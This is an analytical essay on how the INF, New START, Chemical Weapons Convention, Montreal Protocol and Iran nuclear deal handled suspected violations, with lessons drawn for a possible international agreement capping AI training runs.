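The United States released its case gradually and did not name the missile publicly until late 2017. In November 2018 its Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how he thought Russia had disguised the programme. He said Russia had first tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allows for some missiles that will not be based on land. It had then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. By his account, the two sets of tests together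 enabled Russia to develop a banned weapon. Coats did not release the measurements, so outsiders could not verify the distances.

Allies could see more of the evidence. On 4 December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers collectively declared for the first time that the missile violated the treaty, and the alliance's Secretary General said that American intelligence had persuaded them, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Termination of the INF Treaty*. Private briefings can therefore help build a coalition. They are much less useful when the accused state denies the violation, because it can always say that the evidence is false or that it hasn't been shown any.

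In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's launch canister and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, because a static display could not show how far the missile could fly.

#### The 60-day ultimatum

On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty. Defense News (2018) reported that the United States would suspend its own obligations "as a remedy" in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. An American official explained in The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018) that Russia could comply by scrapping the missile or its launcher, or by verifiably shortening the missile's range.

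On paper this followed the law. *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, explains that the right to suspend came from customary law, which matches Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, and the right to withdraw from the INF Treaty itself. But President Trump had announced on 20 October that he would leave the treaty. In a December 2018 briefing, State Department officials said they were carrying out that decision and saw no reason to believe that Russia would comply. The Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Has Less Than Sixty Days to Save the INF Treaty* (2018) cites a leaked memo in which National Security Adviser John Bolton told the Pentagon to develop and deploy ground-launched missiles "at the earliest possible date". The United States also wanted such missiles to counter China, which the treaty did not bind.

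Suspension was mainly a step toward withdrawal. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave the six months' notice that withdrawal required. Russia suspended it in response. During those six months, the Pentagon began making missile parts that the treaty would otherwise have forbidden. The treaty ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty had banned.

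The United States had grounds to leave, since five years of talks had produced nothing and Russia had by then deployed several battalions with the missile. If the United States had stayed, it would have gone on obeying a limit that its only treaty partner ignored. But leaving did not remove the Russian missiles. Russia continued to deny the violation and promised not to deploy missiles of this class where the United States had not done so first. In August 2025 it announced that it no longer felt bound by that promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

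### New START, 2020–2026

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to eighteen inspections a year. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications and held 19 meetings of the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2023).

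The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2022 the United States declined to renew the pause, and on 8 August it notified Russia of an inspection. Within a day Russia had exempted all its facilities from inspection, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The commission was due to discuss the problem in November, but Russia called off the session shortly before it began and refused to set a new date.

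In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia had violated the treaty in two ways. Russia had refused inspections, although the treaty allowed exemptions only for specific conditions at specific sites. It had also missed the 45-day deadline for the commission to meet. The State Department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the warhead limit. But satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile, and the department warned that it could not adequately verify the limit without inspections, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* reports.

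This time the United States needed no secret evidence to support its accusation. Russia had refused the inspectors in writing, and the commission had plainly not met. The two sides disputed whether Russia had a legal excuse. A neutral lawyer could probably have given an opinion on that within days, but the treaty did not provide for one, and the commission that should have discussed the question could not meet without Russia.

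On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START but not withdrawing from it. The treaty has no suspension clause, as the Arms Control Association notes in *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*. Russia's foreign ministry relied on general treaty law, alleging a material breach by the United States and a fundamental change of circumstances. Some of its complaints concerned the treaty, including a claim that the United States had exceeded the limits on weapons. Others concerned American policy towards Russia during the war in Ukraine, which no step under the treaty could have resolved. The suspension worked as a partial exit, because Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits and continue giving notice of missile launches but dropped the means of checking the limits.

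The United States called the suspension invalid and chose countermeasures instead of a suspension of its own. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four:

- It withheld its twice-yearly database on nuclear forces from 30 March 2023.
- It stopped most notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers from 1 June.
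- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the standing clearance for their aircraft.
- It withheld telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight.

The State Department warned Russia in advance, offered to reverse each step, kept to the treaty's central limits, and published summary figures for American forces that May. This closely follows the conditions for lawful countermeasures, and of the three cases it is the one in which the response was most clearly a remedy. But it did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia had not asked to inspect an American site since February 2020, so it lost little when the United States cancelled its inspectors' visas. A stronger reply, such as deploying extra warheads, would have broken the central limits, the one part of the treaty that both sides said they were keeping.

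Neither side returned to full compliance before New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the parties had used it in 2021. According to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian daily Kommersant, Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but the United States was not interested because it was wary of China's growing arsenal. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Kommersant wrote in October that not even a tacit understanding remained. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

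On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no deadline or format and did not commit to a treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Trump wants China in any new deal. China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the other two countries each have 5,000 or more, according to CBN's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda*.

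### When each side judges for itself

The common weakness of these treaties is that an accusation and a denial have equal standing. The United States said in 2014 that Russia had broken the INF Treaty, Russia denied it, and the treaty gave nobody the authority to decide who was right. The accused can also make countercharges, as the Soviet Union did when it answered complaints about its Krasnoyarsk radar by complaining about American radars in Greenland and England. Some countercharges may have merit, which makes it even harder for other governments to tell who is at fault. None of the treaties set a deadline for talks to reach a decision. New START's 45-day deadline applied only to holding a meeting, and when Russia missed it, there was no automatic consequence.

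A small technical panel, bound to secrecy and acceptable to both sides, might have helped with the INF Treaty, where the dispute was over the missile's range, which could be measured. The United States could have shown the panel its tracking data without publishing it, but it would still have had to trust the members, and Russia would have had to let them examine the missile. A neutral body would not have resolved every dispute, since Russia could have ignored an adverse ruling on New START as easily as it ignored the American finding.

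Drafters can also reduce the need for secret evidence by choosing rules that outsiders can check. An undeclared AI data centre resembles the Krasnoyarsk radar, because a satellite picture and the list of declared sites might be enough evidence. The size of a training run is more like the range of the 9M729 missile. A government may know it only from an intercepted message or an informant inside the company, and could lose that source by publishing the evidence. If the agreement made an undeclared site or a refused inspection a serious violation in itself, the accuser could act on that violation without revealing its source.

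None of these rules prevented a party from leaving. The ABM and INF treaties let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. This was twice the notice that the NPT required of North Korea. The departing state had to explain its reasons, but no other state had to accept them. The United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001 because it wanted to build missile defences. It did not accuse Russia of any violation, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

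## Deadlines for chemical weapons and assistance for ozone, 1987–2026

The American–Russian treaties left each government to judge whether the other was complying, but each could watch the other's missile bases by satellite. Satellites are of little use against biological weapons, which a laboratory can make indoors in small quantities. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of a violation may consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

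In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk fell ill with anthrax, and at least 66 of them died. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and the Soviet government answered that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, but nobody had the right to inspect it. Soviet doctors presented the infected-meat explanation in the United States in 1988, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that summer, and the team later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Inspectors with the victims' addresses and the weather records could have worked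 this out in 1979.

During negotiations in Geneva on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), several governments wanted inspections that an accused state could not refuse. The United States proposed them in 1984, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle in August 1987. American and British officials then had to consider having foreign inspectors in their own defence laboratories, and much of the remaining negotiation was about what a host state could keep out of inspectors' view. The CWC entered into force in April 1997 and now has 193 parties. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has inspectors under a Director-General, an Executive Council of 41 states, and an annual Conference of all the parties.

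### From a question to an inspection

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets a party that doubts another's conduct ask it for clarification. The other party must reply within 10 days with enough information to answer the doubt and an explanation of how that information resolves the matter.

The questioner can also go through the Executive Council. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the accused state has 10 days to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the answer back, for a maximum of 12 days. If the answer is inadequate, the questioner can ask for more, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the matter is unresolved after 60 days, or sooner if it is urgent, the questioner can request a special session of the Conference, which a third of the members must support.

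Parties "should, whenever possible" try to clarify a doubt before requesting a challenge inspection, but they may request one without taking any of these steps. A state therefore gains no time by ignoring a question if another party is willing to request an inspection.

The requesting state must name the site, if possible with coordinates accurate to one second of arc, and state its concern, the rule at issue and the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General must acknowledge the request within an hour. The remaining deadlines are in *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the same website. For a site that the host never declared, they run as follows:

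| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the Council receives the request | The Council's last chance to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The Director-General tells the host which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after landing | The host accepts the proposed boundary of the site or proposes a wider one |
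| 36 hours after landing | The host brings the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours after landing | The host lets the team inside |
| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report |

A host can keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after they land. With the minimum notice added, it has up to five days to prepare. Host and inspectors may spend up to 72 hours of that time arguing over the boundary. If they still disagree, the host's wider boundary becomes final, but it must enclose the whole area that the requester named, and the 108-hour limit still applies.

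The timetable is much tighter for sites that a state has declared, such as chemical plants. The host must bring the inspection team to the site boundary within 24 hours and let it in after a briefing of at most three hours. A state that hides a site therefore gets about four times as long to prepare it as a state that declares one. The negotiators allowed the extra time because an undeclared site may well be a military base with no connection to chemical weapons, but a state that is cheating can use that time too.

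In the earlier case of States A and B, these rules would put inspectors inside B's building in the second week, even allowing for travel, and produce a final report by about the seventh. The training run had ten weeks left, so both steps would come before it ended. MIRI later borrowed from the CWC's rules for its draft AI agreement. But the CWC's timetable was closely fitted to chemicals, as its rules on exit searches show. Inspectors may log, photograph and search departing vehicles, but not people on foot or their private cars. These rules make it hard to remove a tank of nerve agent, but someone could carry out a copy of an AI model on a drive in their pocket.

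### Managed access

Once inside, the team works under managed access, which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing for banned substances. It can also let the team choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of opening them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

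If the host covers an object, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the object is unconnected to the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may cite national security or its own constitution to limit access, but may not use either to conceal a breach. The inspectors' final report must describe how much access and cooperation they received, so other governments will learn if a host covered everything.

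This arrangement works because inspectors can often collect evidence without learning the host's secrets. A swab from a wall can reveal nerve agent without revealing how the factory next door makes its medicines. This is harder at a data centre. If the dispute is over what the computers have been calculating, a host that logs them off hides the evidence itself. An AI agreement could also require the host to offer an alternative proof, but its drafters would have to work out what that proof could be.

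### A vote to stop and a vote to start

The Executive Council can halt a challenge inspection only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the CWC. Three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite rule. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must vote in favour before an inspection can begin, and the Council has 96 hours to decide. China had pressed for more than a simple majority, and 30 votes was the compromise. After about 25 days the inspectors submit a progress report, and their work then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. No one has used these provisions because the treaty cannot enter into force until several more states, including the United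 States and China, ratify it.

The important difference is that an abstention helps the inspectors under the CWC but helps the accused government under the test-ban treaty.

The IAEA Board's 2011 vote on Syria illustrates the effect. Of the Board's 35 members, 17 voted for a finding, 6 voted against and 11 abstained. If the same vote had been on an inspection, the test-ban treaty's rule, applied to 35 members, would have required 21 votes in favour, so the inspection would have been rejected. Under the CWC's rule, it would have gone ahead unless 27 members voted to stop it. The comparison is rough, because some members that abstained on a finding might have supported an inspection. But many governments prefer to abstain on contentious cases, so the default will often decide the outcome.

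Both treaties also prevent a state from using a legal dispute to gain time, as it could through arbitration under the IAEA's model agreement. The CWC's *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes* provides for negotiation and, if both sides agree, the International Court of Justice, but does not affect the inspection procedure or sanctions. The test-ban treaty has a similar clause. According to FAS's *Article VI*, an analysis of that treaty's dispute rules, the clause makes clear that a party cannot invoke them to avoid or delay a clarification request or an on-site inspection.

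### What follows an inspection

The deadlines end with the inspectors' report. The Executive Council must review the report as soon as it arrives and consider whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the CWC's scope, and whether the requester abused its right to request an inspection. If the requester did abuse that right, the Council can consider charging it some of the cost. But the CWC sets no date for the Council to reach a conclusion, and decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41, so obtaining a finding of non-compliance is far harder than starting an inspection.

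If the Council sees a problem, it asks the state to correct it within a specified time. If the state does not, Article XII lets the Conference, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights under the CWC until it complies. In more serious cases, the Conference can recommend collective measures to the parties or take the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

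Under the CWC, suspension applies to the violator's rights, and the other parties remain bound by their duties. No state may make nerve agent in response to another state making it. Most parties do not want chemical weapons, so they give up little by following this rule. Parties to a cap on AI training might be less willing to accept such a rule, because they would be giving up something that they want and that a violator could use to overtake them.

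### The Navalny questions, 2020–2021

The best-known use of the clarification procedure concerned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, who collapsed on a flight from Siberia on 20 August 2020. A German military laboratory found that he had been poisoned with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. Laboratories in France and Sweden agreed, as did the OPCW that October. Russia invited OPCW experts to visit, but the two sides could not agree on terms and the visit never took place.

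On 5 October 2021, more than thirteen months after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, 45 states asked Russia in writing, under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, what it had done to investigate a chemical weapon attack on its territory. Russia replied within the 10 days the article allows, but the 45 states did not consider the reply an answer. Russia had denied responsibility and put its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

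Russia met the deadline, but a state can do that with a denial and a list of counter-questions. The CWC requires a "sufficient" answer but appoints no one to judge it, so the states that asked can only decide for themselves whether the answer is sufficient and, if it isn't, move to the next step. None of the 45 states asked for a challenge inspection.

Russia did later face a consequence outside the compliance procedure when, in November 2023, it failed to win enough votes to keep its seat on the Executive Council. Britain continued its accusations in November 2026, when the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called Russia the gravest threat to the CWC and alleged that Russian forces were using riot-control agents in Ukraine. Britain asked the OPCW to identify those responsible for the attacks in Ukraine, but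 it did not ask for a challenge inspection either.

### Syria, 2013–2021

Syria is the only state whose rights the OPCW has suspended. It joined the CWC in September 2013 under Western pressure, weeks after a sarin attack killed many civilians in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, and ships took them out of the country in 2014 for destruction. Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued.

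The OPCW soon had a fact-finding mission investigating the attacks, but the mission had no mandate to say who was responsible, as the International Peace Institute (2017) explains. A joint OPCW-UN body did have that mandate. It attributed three attacks in 2014 and 2015 to Syrian forces, and then the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. In November 2017, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution extending that body's mandate. The CWC's members needed a route that avoided the Council, and in June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted to have the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators.

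The new Investigation and Identification Team issued its first report in April 2020. It covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with a chlorine cylinder that fell through the roof of a hospital. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried them out. Syria had not given the team access or cooperated with it.

From this point the case did follow a timetable, which OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) sets out. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to:

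- declare the places where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah,
- declare any chemical weapons it still had, and
- resolve the gaps in its declaration of 2013.

The Council also told the Director-General to report within 100 days and decided in advance to recommend action to the Conference if Syria missed its deadline. This avoided a second debate over whether missing it mattered. The decision passed by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, and needed 28 votes in favor.

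The Director-General reported on 14 October that Syria had done none of the three things. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the OPCW. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reported that France led the motion with the support of 46 states, and that this was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member since its foundation in 1997.

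The suspension came 49 months after the attacks on Ltamenah. Governments and investigators took 37 of those months to create a body that could assign blame and to complete its first report. The deadlines governed only the last year, and even then about six months passed between Syria's failure to comply and the Conference's vote.

The suspension had no obvious effect on Assad's government. Syria remained bound by the CWC and could still attend meetings and submit documents, and few states had ever voted with it. It did not complete the three measures. A state that has used nerve agent on its own towns is unlikely to disarm to recover a vote in The Hague. The suspension put the violation on record and listed what Syria would have to do, and a later government could work from that list.

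### Syria after Assad, 2024–2026

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government invited the OPCW in, and from March 2025 OPCW teams visited sites, took samples, interviewed former weapons experts and collected documents that inspectors had sought for a decade. In May 2026 the teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration in June. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first such operation in Syria since 2014.

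These discoveries confirmed that the OPCW's staff had been right to doubt Syria's 2013 declaration, and showed how much Assad's government had hidden from them. The government had declared 26 sites, but the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal that 67 states had sponsored. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) quotes the OPCW as citing a "significant change in circumstances". But Syria had not met the condition set in 2021, which required the Director-General to report that all the measures were complete. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, by Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, notes that 19 of the 26 open questions about the programme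 remained unresolved at the end of June. It explains that the Council could restore Syria's rights anyway because the Conference had authorised it in November 2025 to do so in the light of "any progress made". OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) adds that the Conference's decision creates no precedent.

There is a good case for lifting Syria's suspension before every question was closed. The new government had inherited demands addressed to the people it had overthrown, and some answers may have been lost when they fell. Waiting would have punished a government for telling the truth. But another suspended state can now argue that its own partial progress should be enough, whatever the text says about precedent. An AI agreement could provide for this in advance by restoring some rights when a state opens its sites and the rest when inspectors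 have finished.

Lack of money may now limit the OPCW's work more than lack of access. In November 2026 its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, attributes the shortfall largely to unpaid American contributions and reports that the OPCW may have to pause its work on banned munitions in Syria.

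### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and November 2026. The OPCW trains and holds exercises for these inspections, so a lack of preparation does not explain the absence of known requests.

Deterrence is at most a partial explanation. The threat of inspection may have prevented some violations, but it did not deter Syria, and the United States has publicly accused several other members of breaking the CWC. If governments had confidence in the procedure, they would have had good reason to use it in these cases.

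Some governments may fear retaliation. A state that demands entry to a rival's laboratory can expect a demand for entry to its own, and managed access reduces this risk without removing it. This could explain why the United States and Russia have not demanded inspections of each other, but it does not explain the American approach to Myanmar well. In 2019 the United States said that Myanmar had failed to declare an old chemical weapons programme and might still have weapons at a former production site. The site was known, and Myanmar could not retaliate in kind. The United States chose private talks, probably because it thought Myanmar's government might cooperate and saw no reason to humiliate it.

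The poisonings raise a different difficulty, because a request must name a place and almost any well-equipped laboratory could produce a few millilitres of nerve agent. Even a government certain of Russia's guilt might not have known which place to name.

Syria's accusers knew of suspicious sites but had reason to fear that inspectors would find nothing. In November 2016 the Council ordered regular inspections of two Syrian research centres, at Barzah and Jamrayah. Inspectors visited them in 2017 and saw nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations. In April 2018 the United States destroyed the Barzah centre with missiles and described it as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Whichever view was correct, Syria could cite the inspections in its defence. A state that demands an inspection risks its reputation if the team finds nothing, and the host gets five days' notice before the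 team looks.

Syria's accusers also had alternatives to a challenge inspection. The Security Council had imposed duties on Syria in 2013, and the fact-finding mission was already investigating attacks. The 2020 law article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that about 98 per cent of the attacks had been attributed to Assad's forces, so by then the accusers hardly needed such an inspection to learn who was responsible. But the alternatives were slow. The International Peace Institute notes that an investigation under Article IX could have examined whether a state party had used chemical weapons. The members instead spent years creating new bodies to do this.

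No single explanation covers all the cases, but in every case one government has to make the accusation and bear the embarrassment if it is wrong. The longer states go without using the procedure, the more dramatic the first request will look, and some officials and analysts warned early on that an unused right would lose its credibility. The red-light vote does not help, since it removes only the Council's power to obstruct a request that a state has already made.

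One remedy would be to make short-notice visits routine. New START gave each side a yearly quota of inspections that needed no accusation. An AI inspectorate could have a similar quota and choose some sites at random and others because of unusual power use or chip deliveries. A visit would then imply much less about the host, and a clean result would not embarrass anyone. States would probably insist on a small quota, so the inspectorate would still need a way to inspect urgent cases after it had used up its visits.

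### Help first: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties adopted a very different non-compliance procedure in 1992 and revised it in 1998. The procedure is based on the assumption that a state may fail to comply because it lacks money, equipment or competent officials.

A case can begin in three ways. One party can complain about another, the Protocol's secretariat can raise a problem it notices in a party's data, or a party can report that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. Parties have hardly ever complained about each other, perhaps for the same reasons that states avoid requesting challenge inspections. The secretariat has no trade or laboratories of its own to protect, so it routinely writes to parties about missing or excessive figures.

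The deadlines are relaxed. The secretariat forwards a complaint within two weeks, and the accused party has three months to reply. If it does not, the secretariat sends a reminder. Within six months, the file goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, even if the accused party has still not replied. The Committee looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations, but parties involved in the case may not take part in making them. The annual meeting of all the parties then decides.

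The parties have agreed on a list of possible responses, starting with assistance, including money, equipment and training. Cautions come next, and then suspension of rights under the Protocol, such as trade in the controlled chemicals or access to funding. Richer countries contribute to a Multilateral Fund, which has spent several billion dollars to help developing countries change their factories.

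Russia's case shows how help and pressure can work together. In 1995 Russia and several other formerly communist countries told the parties that they could not end production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals on time. The parties asked Russia for a phase-out plan, made international funding depend on it, and restricted Russian exports of the chemicals over Russia's objections. Foreign donors paid for factory closures, and Russia ended production in 2000, about five years late. Russia had admitted the problem itself because it needed the money, and a procedure based on punishment would not have encouraged that admission.

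The Protocol also inherits a conventional procedure for disputes between states. UNEP's *Article 11*, from the 1985 ozone convention under which the Protocol was made, provides for negotiation, mediation, optional arbitration or court proceedings, and conciliation. This procedure requires one state to bring a dispute against another, and the parties have relied on the Committee instead.

### The return of CFC-11, 2012–2021

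The Committee works mainly from figures that the parties report themselves. Those figures proved unreliable for CFC-11, a gas manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010, with narrow exceptions, and reported production was already close to zero. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but scientists expected the leaks to decline and the amount in the air to fall steadily.

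In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The team concluded that changes in air circulation and faster demolition of old buildings could not fully explain the slowdown. Annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter. Somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, and measurements in Hawaii suggested the source was in eastern Asia.

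In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal substitutes. In May 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol reported that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The team had traced the gas using air measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind. The increase made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the world well enough to locate the rest.

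Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production sites and tightened controls, but the quantities they reported finding were far too small to explain the rise. The parties discussed the emissions at their annual meetings in 2018 and 2019 and commissioned reports from their scientific and technical panels. In February 2021 Montzka's team reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly the 2008–2012 average. A second team, led by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea, found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

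The parties never found China in non-compliance, but the violation ended within about two years of the first publication. The time from disclosure to correction was shorter than in any of the contested nuclear or chemical cases, except possibly that of Iraq, whose violation came to light because it had lost a war.

Air carries CFC-11 across borders, so foreign scientists could measure it in South Korea without China's permission. They had no secret source to protect, so they could publish their data for others to check. Detection still took about five years, because a factory's emissions had to show up against a much larger global background and Montzka's team had to rule out innocent causes before making the claim.

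China also had little to lose by complying. Legal alternatives existed, the offenders were mostly small firms, and the Chinese government gained very little from their savings on foam. It had a reputation to protect and expected more money from the Multilateral Fund. In the nuclear and chemical cases, by contrast, the violator was usually the state, and it wanted the weapon. A mild procedure can work well when a government would rather stop a violation than defend it. It might also work if an AI company exceeded a training cap without its government's knowledge, unless officials saw the finished model and wanted to keep it.

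Finally, the harm built up slowly. The ozone layer will take decades to recover, and the illegal emissions probably delayed that recovery only slightly because they stopped when they did. Some of the new CFC-11 will leak from foam for years, but each year the factories stayed closed still prevented further damage. The parties therefore had time to act, even though the illegal emissions lasted about seven years.

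## How the Iran nuclear deal restored sanctions without a vote, 2015–2026

In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit the nuclear programme it had been defending for more than a decade. The governments it negotiated with wanted a penalty ready in case it broke the agreement. The deal required the UN Security Council to lift the sanctions it had imposed on Iran between 2006 and 2010. Restoring them in the usual way would take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

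Iran made the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union coordinated it. Iran promised that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. For ten years it would also run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, the other parties would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

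The negotiators got around the veto by changing what the UN Security Council votes on. Under *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, a complaint leads to a vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return automatically, a mechanism diplomats call snapback. Russia cannot veto their return because no new sanctions resolution is needed. The United States, Britain or France can veto the resolution that would continue the relief, so any one of them can restore the sanctions against the wishes of the other fourteen members.

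### Sixty-five days on paper

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal and the resolution together set this timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A participant takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, where all the participants sit |
| 15 | The Commission's time runs out, and the complaint can go to foreign ministers, to an advisory board, or to both |
| 30 | The ministers' time runs out, and the board gives a non-binding opinion |
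| 35 | The Commission has had up to five days to consider the opinion, and the complainant may notify the Security Council |
| 45 | If no Council member has proposed a resolution to continue the relief, the Council's president must propose one |
| 65 | Sanctions return at midnight GMT, unless the Council has adopted the resolution |

The complainant decides for itself whether the other side's answer is good enough and whether the breach amounts to "significant non-performance", which the deal does not define. The procedure includes no finding of non-compliance, the stage that took the IAEA Board 37 months in Iran's first case. As a result, no neutral body can dismiss a bad complaint.

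The complainant can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the parties have resolved the issue, so they can still negotiate during the last month. The deadlines in the earlier stages are less firm. *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020) points out that the participants may extend the Joint Commission's 15 days by consensus, and that the deal doesn't limit how many extensions they agree to or how long each one lasts. Iran could not extend the talks alone, but a complainant with doubts about the final step could keep agreeing to extensions indefinitely.

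Iran could complain to the Joint Commission too, but a Council vote could only restore sanctions on Iran. If the United States broke the deal, Iran's only remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments, and the text included its warning that it would.

### Twenty-four days to reach a suspected site

The deal had a separate procedure for sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA had to explain its concern and ask for clarification, and Iran had no deadline for its answer. If the answer was inadequate, the IAEA could request access in writing, which started the clock:

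- Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern.
- If they failed, the Joint Commission had 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by five votes out of eight.
- Iran then had 3 days to do it.

The five-vote threshold was deliberate, or at least convenient, because the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had exactly five votes between them and could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four needed a vote from Iran, Russia or China. The timetable was quick enough. *Joint Commission*, the rules published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required the Commission to meet within three days of a request about access. But if Iran still refused on day 24, the others would have had to begin the main dispute procedure, and sanctions might not have returned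 until day 89.

Opponents of the deal argued that Iran could clean up a site in 24 days. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, compared the rule to giving a drug dealer 24 days' notice of a search. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, replied that work with uranium leaves traces that cannot be removed so quickly.

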